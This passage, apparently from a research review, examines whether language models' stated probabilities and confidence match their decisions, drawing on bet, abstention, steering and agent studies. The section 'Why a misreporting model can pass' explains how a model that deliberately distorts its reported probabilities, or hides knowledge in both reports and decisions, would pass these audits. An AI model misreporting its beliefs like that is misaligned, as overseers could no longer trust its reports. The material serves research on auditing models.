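Yamin and colleagues considered another innocent explanation, that a model might treat some kinds of patient differently whatever their risk, such as being more willing to diagnose older people, who are also more often ill. When they gave the prediction program all the patient's details, the true diagnosis improved its predictions of the model's decisions by less, but still improved them in 12 of the 16 pairings. They interpret this as inconsistency that the details can't explain. However, a language model never sees the true diagnosis, so everything its decision reveals about the outcome must come from the details in its prompt.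 If the prediction program had made full use of those details, the diagnosis could have added nothing, whatever the model believed. The remaining improvement may be only because 200 patients were too few for the program to learn how each detail affected the decisions.

Recalibrating the reports didn't help. It moves each reported probability closer to the true rate of disease while keeping the order, so it can change every 40% to 30% but can't separate patients who were all given 40%. It can also merge neighbouring probabilities, which loses information. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, the estimated mutual information rose from 0.08 to 0.33 after recalibration.

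The models did much better on monotonicity. Nine pairings passed the strict form, six passed only the weak form, and one, Llama on fever, failed both. The first version of the study compared two actions at a time and required choices to move in the sensible direction. In that version, GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations in any task, and most violations by other models involved deferral. Llama on diabetes was the exception, because it often became less likely to diagnose disease as its stated probability of disease rose. It still passed the weak form of the revised test, possibly because that test accepts movement in either direction.

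A further experiment in the first version suggests that the stronger models were reporting an estimate and not just trying to score well. The researchers told the models that they would be penalised by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. If the true probability is p and the report is r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p),

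which is lowest at r = 0 or r = 1 unless p is exactly one half. A model that cared only about its score would therefore have given extreme answers. The reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did when the question was simply repeated. Llama's changed by about 22 points, more than twice its usual variation.

### Why a misreporting model can pass

Yamin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If a model's reports and decisions satisfy both conditions, a nearly rational agent could believe exactly what the model reported and behave exactly as the model did. Meeting these conditions therefore shows that the reports could be the model's beliefs, but other beliefs could have produced the same data.

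Suppose a model deliberately halves every probability it reports and diagnoses a disease whenever its real belief is above 50%. Each report still corresponds to one real belief (40% always means 80%), so the report is sufficient. Halving also preserves the order of the probabilities, so the model's choices shift in one direction as the reported probability rises. An auditor would see the model diagnose disease whenever it reports a probability above 25%, and could conclude that it was sincere and considered a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm. Because the auditor assumed nothing about the model's values, a preference can always explain this kind of lie.

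Selective understatement is easier to catch. If the model reported 40% for two groups of patients but believed the risk was 80% in the first and 40% in the second, it would diagnose only the first group and fail the sufficiency test. It would pass if it also acted as though the first group had a 40% risk, so the test can't detect a model that conceals what it knows in both its reports and its decisions.

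Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that 80% of the patients given a reported probability of 40% were ill, but not whether the model was dishonest or badly calibrated. The prompt could also state how bad each type of error is. If those instructions imply a decision threshold of 50% and the model's threshold is 25%, its reports and decisions disagree, provided that it weighs the errors as instructed.

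### One hidden belief and 16 outputs

Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) state the costs and drop the assumption that a single report is the model's belief. They treat every output, whether a probability or a decision, as a noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief, z, and ask how well one value of z predicts all of a model's outputs for a case.

Their model has three parts. First, z varies from case to case according to a distribution estimated from the data. Second, the stated probability follows a beta distribution, a standard bell-like or U-shaped curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

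stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

Its average is z, and a larger φ means less noise. If φ is 20 and z is 0.4, reports will have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Third, the chance that the model takes an action in decision j depends on z through

ln[Pr(act) / (1 − Pr(act))] = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln[z / (1 − z)],

where βⱼ must be positive. The action is therefore always more likely at a higher belief, so monotonicity is built in. Answers on a five-point scale follow a similar formula with several cutoffs. Given z, the outputs are assumed to be independent of one another, which means that z has to account for any connection between them.

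The decision formula is easier to read in terms of odds. If t is the belief at which the model acts half the time, the odds that it acts are

(odds of z ÷ odds of t) raised to the power βⱼ.

If the threshold is 1/3 (odds of 1 to 2), a belief of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, which are twice the threshold's. With a β of 2, the odds of acting are then 2² = 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. With a β of 6, the chance is more than 98%. The threshold sets how high the belief must be before the model is likely to act, and β sets how closely its actions follow that threshold.

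The experiment covered nine models and three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease and needs screening;
- whether a given player in a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify hidden enemies, is a werewolf;
- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average response.

For each case, a model gave three reports (a probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely") and made 13 decisions. Each report and decision had its own prompt, and the model reasoned before answering.

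### How much one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones, and predictability broadly rose with general capability.

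They also predicted decisions of a type, or on a subject, that they had left out of the fitting. For these predictions, they used the threshold given in the instructions instead of a fitted one. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones, so an observer would have to study a weaker model separately in each new setting.

For the best models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other outputs combined, measured by how far concordance exceeded 0.5. For example, if the other outputs together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. This is the strongest evidence so far that a capable model's stated probabilities are closely connected to what it does.

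A model's reports and decisions could agree without sharing a belief, because two processes that both judge cases accurately will agree with each other. If a capable model's report and decision came from separate but accurate readings of the same patient file, one hidden number would predict both, but that number would be the patient's risk rather than a shared belief. Consistency would then rise with capability because more capable models are more accurate. Agreement on cases that the model gets wrong is therefore better evidence of a shared belief than agreement on cases that it gets right.

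Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers for each case, and it predicted no better than the version with one. An agent of Smets's kind needs two numbers for a yes-or-no question, such as the support for each answer, but its bets depend only on its betting probability. If it also reported that probability whenever asked for one, one hidden number would be enough. The result therefore doesn't count against a credal level, but it does make it less likely that these models were reporting bare support while acting on something else, unless the amount of belief they left open varied little from case to case.

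The inferred belief also did well on the sufficiency test. For highly capable models, the average remaining connection between decisions and outcomes was less than 5% of the rate at which the outcomes occurred. This fits the suspicion that noise in single reports caused some of the failures in the medical study, because combining 16 outputs averages out much of the noise. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the measures differed and the researchers inferred each belief from all 16 outputs, including the decision they were testing. The belief therefore already contained some of the information in that decision.

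### Three wordings of the same decision

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. For kidney disease, one set was:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- decide whether to screen, when missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

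In the second wording, screening is better when 4p exceeds 1 − p, or again when p is above 1/5. Replacing the 4 with 2, 9 or 19 gives thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%. An agent that only minimises expected losses should make the same choice in all three versions.

A model with high concordance can rank patients perfectly and still use the wrong threshold, so Smolin and Wilder compared each model's fitted threshold with the instructed one. Of the three models they chose as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra had the fitted threshold closest to the instructed one, Qwen3 32B's was further away and the small Gemma 3 4B's was the furthest.

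The weaker models' thresholds also differed between equivalent wordings. If risk aversion explains their reluctance to bet, their thresholds should have exceeded the break-even probability by a larger proportion at long odds. An agent that owned 10 points and valued them by their logarithm would need about a 37% chance of winning to accept a bet that gained 2 points or lost 1, compared with a break-even probability of 33%. For a bet that gained 19 or lost 1, it would need 9%, nearly twice the break-even 5%. Another possible cause is the phrase "would recommend" in the prompt's question about accepting the bet, since people who write about gambling often advise against it.

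Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have something like a degree of belief, because their choices under all three wordings rise and fall together, but may not hold it as a probability. On this view, a model that says 60% and refuses a bet with a threshold of 33% may rank cases the same way in its reports and its bets but use inconsistent scales for the two. An observer could still learn from its bets which claims it treats as more likely, but couldn't convert a single bet into a probability without first measuring how that model responds to bets.

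No threshold in these experiments was above 33.3%. The models that Wang and colleagues tested went wrong mainly at thresholds of 91% and 99%, so good results at low thresholds don't show that newer models would hold back when they should.

### Different runs, different beliefs

The models reasoned separately before each output, so a model might reach one conclusion before giving a probability and another before making a decision. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per subject, a model reasoned about the question five times without being told to give a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability, giving 25 answers per case.

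About half of the variation among answers to the same case was between reasoning traces, and the rest was among answers that followed the same trace. A model could therefore reach 45% in one run and 30% in another. If it decided to screen at a threshold of 33% in the first run and reported 30% in the second, the two outputs would conflict even though each followed from the reasoning before it.

In a larger version, the researchers used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and took all 16 outputs from each. Reports and decisions usually predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. Evidence from a different run still had considerable predictive value, so much of a model's belief about a case persists from one run to the next.

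This experiment also helps address the worry that accuracy alone produces agreement. Every run uses the same patient, so the patient's true risk can't explain why a report and a decision agree better when they share reasoning. Something in that reasoning must have influenced both. However, the reasoning may have contained a phrase such as "fairly unlikely" that both outputs could copy, as Ouyang and Sui's traders could copy their own forecasts. The two models were also not the strongest of the nine.

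Asking for the report and the decision in separate contexts prevents the model from copying one into the other, but the model can then form a different belief in each context. Experimenters can estimate how much of a mismatch comes from differences between runs by comparing outputs both within a single run of reasoning and across separate runs.

### Does consistency rise with capability?

Smolin and Wilder found that consistency generally increased with capability, but the pattern was weaker in the betting study. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of that study, reports rank correlations between models' consistency and their performance on each task. These ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 for betting and averaged 0.51 over all the experiments. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant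 at the 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations did, the one for the use of a search tool. The results therefore neither establish nor rule out a strong relationship with capability.

The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder tested models from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-5.6, while the betting study covered a narrower range, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The studies also ranked models differently, one by a general capability index and the other by performance on the task itself.

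Reasoning may matter as much as capability. Smolin and Wilder had the models reason before every output, whereas the token probabilities in the betting study came from single-letter answers given without reasoning first. The medical study's comparison of two versions of GPT-5 suggests that reasoning makes a difference, since the decisions added much less information beyond the report when the model reasoned at length.

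Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found something similar for preferences. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and an unrelated outcome. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model met this standard in 25% of comparisons, the middle one in 54% and the largest in 41%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58%, 74% and 59%. The largest model did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning. The experiment measured preferences between outcomes rather than beliefs about facts, but it shows that a trend with capability can disappear when researchers compare models of one family under the same conditions.

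The betting task was also stricter, because a small change in the model's belief near the market price could change which side of the bet was correct. In the later study, the model only had to accept or refuse, it saw no new evidence, and the researchers could combine several of its outputs before predicting another. Their fitted thresholds also adjusted for a model that consistently acted too early or too late, whereas the betting study would have counted this tendency as an error.

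Task difficulty is another possible explanation. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured what share of a model's error came from random variation instead of repeated mistakes. As Qwen3 models got larger, that share fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Forecasting company revenues years ahead may be hard enough for larger models to vary as much as smaller ones. But predicting the results of unfamiliar experiments isn't easy either, and Smolin and Wilder found their trend there too.

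Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the nine newer models the betting task, with and without reasoning before the report. If these stronger models still bet on the wrong side in both conditions, the difference lies in the task or the scoring. If they bet on the wrong side only when they don't reason before reporting, the earlier models' inconsistency may have come more from how the researchers asked for the probability than from a failure to act on it.

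## Measurements inside the model: what stated confidence reports

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's hidden belief from its reports and decisions. Researchers can also look for that belief in the calculations that produce those outputs. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues made an early attempt in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024), using the probabilities a model gives to the next word.

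### Odds for the next word

Mondal and colleagues gave open models from May 2024 an unfinished text about a fair die, ending "The die lands on face", and measured the probability they gave each number as the next word. They called these probabilities the models' "revealed belief" and compared them with the models' answers to a multiple-choice question about the odds. For a single die, the larger models almost always chose the right odds, but their next-word probabilities were uneven and tended to favour 1. The largest error for any one face averaged between 6 and 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

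The next-word probabilities were sometimes the better measure. When the text said the roll was even, the models gave odd numbers almost no probability, but many of them wrongly answered the multiple-choice question about the same roll.

These results are weak evidence that the models held two conflicting beliefs. All the faces of a fair die are equally likely, so a model that always guesses 1 is right as often as one that varies its guesses. Its preference for 1 therefore implies nothing about the odds it believes. When the odds are uneven, a good guesser shouldn't match them. If one of two options has a probability of 2/3, always choosing it is right 2/3 of the time, but choosing it at random 2/3 of the time is right only 5/9 of the time. A model completing a text is also predicting what a writer would put next, and writers don't pick numbers at random.

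*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) treats the same gap as one between knowing a distribution and sampling from it. The paper reduces the bias by adapting rejection sampling, which draws candidates from a simple distribution and keeps only some of them. For example, if a fair coin is marked 0 and 1, keeping every 0 and a quarter of the 1s makes 20% of the kept results 1s. On this view, a model that favours one face of a die is bad at producing random numbers but may still know the odds.

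Later studies of confidence used questions with a right answer and gave the model a separate decision to make. That decision can depend on the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right.

### An implicit threshold

Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues ran such a study in four phases and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each.

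In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and, in a separate query, a stated confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The raw token probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided each model's log-odds by a constant, which they found using another 1,000 questions. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, which would turn a raw probability of 99% into about 75% if there were only two options.

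The second phase added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o chose it for 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. Its token-probability confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstained half the time. This was about 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. They report 77% for GPT-4o, but their published coefficients for a statistical model using confidence alone imply about 56%. Their formulas imply that, at 60% confidence on a question of average difficulty, Gemma would abstain about 23% of the time and DeepSeek about 68%. The prompt set no penalty for errors, so it gave no basis for calling either threshold wrong. Like the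 models DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, Gemma and DeepSeek differed in how much confidence they required before acting.

### Altering Gemma's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone running an open model can read and change these numbers. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma to test whether confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it.

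They averaged Gemma's activations separately over 25 questions on which its best answer was far more probable than the option to abstain and 25 on which it was only slightly more probable. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then used a technique called activation steering to push Gemma's activations along this direction, or the opposite way, while it answered 500 new questions.

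Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without any push. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% under the low-confidence push and 54% under the high-confidence push. Gemma was therefore right on about 51% of the questions it answered under the high-confidence push but not the low-confidence one, if its other answers were the same under both. This suggests that the high-confidence push overcame some justified caution.

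The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because Gemma always picked its most probable option, so moving probability away from abstaining was bound to make it abstain less. The researchers also built the direction from questions that included the option to abstain, so it may represent a tendency to choose that option as well as confidence in an answer.

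### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula for the threshold at which a model with a given confidence would abstain half the time:

tipping point = shift + scale × confidence.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. With 80% confidence, its tipping point would be 80%.

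| Model | Scale | Shift | Tipping point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on its own confidence, but it was very cautious overall. Gemma gave its confidence too little weight relative to the instructed threshold, since a ten-point rise in confidence offset only a 6.6-point rise in the threshold. The published tipping points leave out the fitted effect of question difficulty, which treats every question as one that GPT-4o always got wrong. For a question of average difficulty, Gemma's tipping point rises to about 62% and DeepSeek's to about 96%, so DeepSeek was less cautious than its instructions required.

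Gemma's low scale may also result from how the researchers chose its prompt. With the wording used for the other models, the threshold barely affected Gemma's behavior, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. The scale is the effect of confidence divided by the effect of the threshold, so choosing a prompt that strengthens the threshold's effect tends to lower the scale. Errors in measuring confidence would lower it too.

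All four models responded to the threshold, unlike most of the small models in Moon's experiments. But after the instruction, their token probabilities already reflected much of the decision. GPT-4o's correlation between confidence and abstention was −0.91 using its confidence from the fourth phase, but −0.69 using its confidence from the first. A fair test of whether confidence predicts a choice must therefore measure confidence before the model is told about the choice.

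### The decision–truth gap

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its concordance with correctness (the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one) was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability. It was therefore unclear why stated confidence predicted abstention so well.

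Kumaran investigated this in June 2026 in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, the study mentioned earlier. The model stated its confidence in an answer, and then either committed to the answer or abstained. It didn't learn that it could abstain until after it had stated its confidence. The query asking for the decision didn't include the stated confidence, so the model couldn't copy it or adjust the decision to fit it.

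For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

decision–truth gap = concordance with the decision − concordance with correctness.

Concordance with the decision is the chance that an answer the model stood by had higher confidence than one it withheld. For example, GPT-4o's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 had a concordance of 0.84 with its decisions and 0.61 with correctness on the factual questions.

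The table shows the gaps for four models that answered without reasoning first. SimpleQA contains the factual questions, and MMLU-Pro contains science and mathematics problems with ten options.

| Model and questions | Confidence in words | Confidence from 0 to 100 | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
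| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated in words, about 0.02 for token probability, and 0.20 for numerical confidence. The last figure excludes Gemma 4's results on MMLU-Pro, where the model answered "100" almost every time.

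The decision prompt urged caution and falsely warned that some questions had no correct option. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gaps remained. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, had a median gap of 0.16 across four sets of questions. These models had their earlier reasoning in context both when they stated their confidence and when they decided, so some of the agreement between the two may come from the shared text.

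### Why a truthful report could produce the same gap

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with a model's reports. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence in half of its answers and 80% in the other half, and stands by only the answers it puts at 80%. Its stated confidence has a concordance of 1 with its decisions but about 0.62 with correctness, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong. The gap is 0.38, larger than any in the table, even though the model's reports are accurate and it acts on them.

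Kumaran considered a more general form of this objection. A gap could arise in either of two ways. Stated confidence might be a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, with the model standing by its answer if the estimate passes a simple threshold. Or stated confidence might combine such an estimate with a readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

To distinguish them, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. For each model and set of questions, he fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the actual stated confidence to get a residual. If the line predicted 70% for an answer and the model stated 85%, the residual would be +15 points. Kumaran argued that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of the truth, the residual would be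 random error and would predict neither correctness nor the decision.

The part of stated confidence that token probability didn't explain predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median concordance of 0.64. Its median concordance with correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that stated confidence didn't explain still separated right answers from wrong ones, with a median concordance of 0.69.

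This rules out random error that affects only the report, because such error couldn't predict a decision made in a separate query. But it doesn't rule out a lasting error in the model's estimate of its own accuracy. A model that overrates its knowledge of chess will state too much confidence in its chess answers and stand by too many of them. The excess confidence will predict its decisions but not its accuracy, as the residual did. The model's reports would then still express the belief it acts on, even though that belief is mistaken.

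Kumaran also points out that the residual's concordance with correctness was below 0.5 in several cases, which would be odd if the residual contained extra evidence about the truth. The method can produce this result on its own. If a model reports the same confidence for nearly every answer, subtracting the fitted line leaves the highest residuals on the answers with the lowest token probabilities, which are more often wrong. This happened with Gemma 4's numerical confidence on MMLU-Pro, where almost every figure was 100. Token probability had a concordance of 0.80 with correctness, and the residual had 0.215, close to the 0.20 that reversing the token-probability ranking would give.

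### What the activations add

Kumaran next looked at Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. Earlier research had found that Gemma 3 uses activations at this position when it states its confidence. He trained two probes, which are simple statistical models, on these activations, one to predict whether the answer was right and the other to predict whether Gemma would later stand by it.

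The best decision probe had a concordance of 0.94, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. Both forms of stated confidence and token probability together predicted the decision with a concordance of only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the coming decision that these measures did not capture. The decision probe reached only 0.68 before the answer options appeared, so the signal developed mostly as Gemma processed the options and its answer. The signal also divided the answers into two clusters. The smaller held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained.

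The higher score for decisions isn't surprising, since a model's activations produce its decisions, while correctness depends on facts the model may not know. The calibrated model in the last example would show the same difference. The directions used by the two probes are more informative. They were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (identical directions would score 1). But Gemma 4 withheld 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so its decisions had little connection with correctness anyway. Gemma 3 showed a clearer difference, withholding 62% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, and its two directions were also almost unrelated.

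Kumaran then used steering to test for a causal link. He found one direction in Gemma 4's activations that separated high from low stated confidence, and another that separated high from low token probability. He removed the overlap between them and pushed the activations along each direction as the model decided whether to stand by its answer. Pushing towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing towards high stated confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already stood by about 85% of its answers. Pushing along the token probability direction also changed its decisions.

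This is stronger evidence than the steering in the earlier study, because the directions came from activations recorded before Gemma had any option to abstain. It shows that an internal state linked to stated confidence, but not to token probability, can change what the model does. It doesn't show that stating a figure influences the decision. It also doesn't settle whether the state is a mistaken estimate of accuracy or a readiness to commit, because changing either would change the decision.

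All of this activation evidence comes from Gemma models, whose internals are open. Researchers could steer stated confidence separately only in Gemma 4, because the two directions overlapped too much in Gemma 3. The decision–truth gap also appeared in closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, but without access to their activations, researchers can't check whether it has the same internal cause. Even token probabilities were unavailable for two of the four reasoning models.

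### If stated confidence is readiness to stand by an answer

If Kumaran's interpretation is correct, a model could, in an extreme case, give 100 answers, state high confidence in 70 of them and stand by exactly those 70. Suppose 35 of those 70 answers are correct, as are 15 of the other 30. The model's stated confidence matches its choices perfectly, but its high-confidence answers are no more likely to be right than the rest. Agreement between stated confidence and choices would therefore not show that either tracks the truth.

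The real models did better than this, all abstaining more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But the example shows the danger of using one kind of output to check the other. If a developer lets an agent act whenever its stated confidence is high, the rule may mostly allow actions the agent was already inclined to take.

Token probability isn't always a better measure than stated confidence. In four of seven comparisons on the reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning, so the probability of the final token captures only part of it.

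Stated confidence is closely tied to decisions, but that isn't enough to place it at Smets's pignistic level. A pignistic probability is calculated from the evidence for a claim. A readiness to commit that has nothing to do with the evidence would belong to neither of Smets's levels. The experiments also offered no bets and set no penalties, so they can't show what probability a model's decision implied.

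### Whether training can change what the report measures

Stated confidence may leave out information contained in the model's activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reported near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence had a concordance of 0.55 with correctness, while a probe of its activations reached 0.81. The probe's result is well above the 0.66 that Kumaran found in the larger Gemma 4, but the questions were different, so how well a probe can predict correctness may depend heavily on the task.

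Cacioli tried to train the model to report more of this information. He had it answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and used the number of correct answers as the target for its stated confidence. His planned version excluded questions that the model usually got wrong, so almost all the targets were high, and concordance fell to 0.51. An unplanned second version included every question and raised concordance to 0.77. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave 0.50, so the improvement came from matching targets to questions rather than from practice in stating a figure.

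The trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95%. It was right about 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was badly calibrated. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell from 57% to 50%. The second version needs repeating because Cacioli designed it after seeing the first one fail.

Cacioli didn't give the model the option to abstain, so the experiment can't show whether its decisions would have improved along with its reports. If training changed only the reports, making them more accurate could have made them match the model's decisions less closely.

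## Agents that report beliefs while acting over many steps

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one question and one choice. An agent that searches the web, writes code or plays a game makes a long series of choices, and each result can change its beliefs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, recorded a research agent trying to identify a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps, jumped to 85% when it opened a page about the right man, and ended at 95%. Comparing the fourth report with the last action would show a mismatch even if every action matched the agent's belief when it acted.

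An agent's values are also harder to know. A bet comes with stated stakes, but nobody tells a coding agent how many points it loses by rerunning its tests. If it reruns them, it may doubt its code, or it may be fairly sure of the code but care a lot about avoiding mistakes.

Reports and actions can also change at different rates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured models' political views before and after web research, using both direct questions and tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. GPT-5's stated views shifted by 1.7% and its tool choices by 9.9%. When another model tried to persuade it over several rounds, its stated views changed early, while its tool choices kept changing. These opinions have no correct probability, and using a third model to judge which side each action favoured may have added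 errors.

### Asking without changing the action

An agent's written beliefs can influence what it does next, as with Ouyang and Sui's traders. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted words of confidence or doubt into the reasoning of models that could either answer a problem themselves or delegate it to a tool. In all 18 combinations of open model and task, the models delegated more often after doubt than after confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. Whether the inserted words changed a model's decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem alone.

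Asking a model for a confidence figure may have less effect than giving it one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the request left accuracy unchanged on eight tasks. But those tasks had no later actions for the figure to influence.

One solution is to question a copy of the agent. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) had models play Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. After each public statement, the players privately answered questions in copies of their conversations, so neither the questions nor the answers entered the game. As with any separate query, though, the copy may form a different belief from the agent's. According to *Confident at the moment of action*, repeating a question about a frozen position in this system changed the answer 34.8% of the time.

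Researchers can also infer a belief from activations without asking the model anything, but they then have to show that it uses what they found.

### Chess with a hidden royal piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Bhushan Joshi, August 2026) asked for the belief and the action in the same reply. The model played a version of chess in which each player, from their fourth turn on, can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares it considered most likely to hold the opponent's royal piece, with a probability for each and a remainder for "some other piece". The software recorded the royal piece's actual location.

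The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games against a simple program. It captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was. A calibrated player would have been right more than 31 times on average. The two batches of games gave similar results, with 0 of 22 correct in one and 1 of 40 in the other.

This result is mainly about calibration, because it compares the model's reports with the truth rather than with its moves. A player who thinks a piece is probably royal has a strong reason to capture it. The 62 captures therefore agreed with the model's reports, which were wrong.

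The position was also very hard to judge. Even a program with full access to the game's internal state couldn't reliably beat equal probabilities once players could move the royal status. The model should have spread its probability widely, as a player who knew nothing would have. Its squared error on captures was about seven times that player's.

Other models did better, though on very few captures:

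| Model | High-confidence captures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a longer output limit | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 |

Most differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Flash-Lite is also unusual, since a separate benchmark had ranked it the worst calibrated of 15 models.

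Joshi tested consistency separately by checking whether the model captured pieces on squares it had named. In a set of 91 captures, 24 (26.4%) were on named squares. The expected figure was 29.2% if reports and captures were unrelated, so there was no sign that the reports guided the captures. In one game, the model put 70% on one square and 20% on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece turned out to be royal, and the model won.

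Capturing an unnamed piece can be consistent with the model's stated beliefs, because the piece may be valuable in itself or the model may have had no legal way to capture the ones it suspected. A stronger test would count the turns on which the model could have taken a piece it thought was probably royal but did something else.

Long games also made the reports harder to collect. The share of replies containing both a valid move and a valid set of probabilities fell from 86% in the model's first 25 turns to 48% in the next 25. In ordinary chess with the same reply format, it fell from 86% to 66%. Reports from late in a game therefore cover only the turns on which the model still followed the format, and its beliefs on the other turns may have been different.

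### From observations to beliefs, and from beliefs to actions

An agent can play badly because it misreads the evidence, or because it reads the evidence well but then chooses the wrong action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured these two steps separately. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in a simple form of poker, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated games with two actions. In the repeated games, the opponent chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities, which the model had to work out from earlier rounds.

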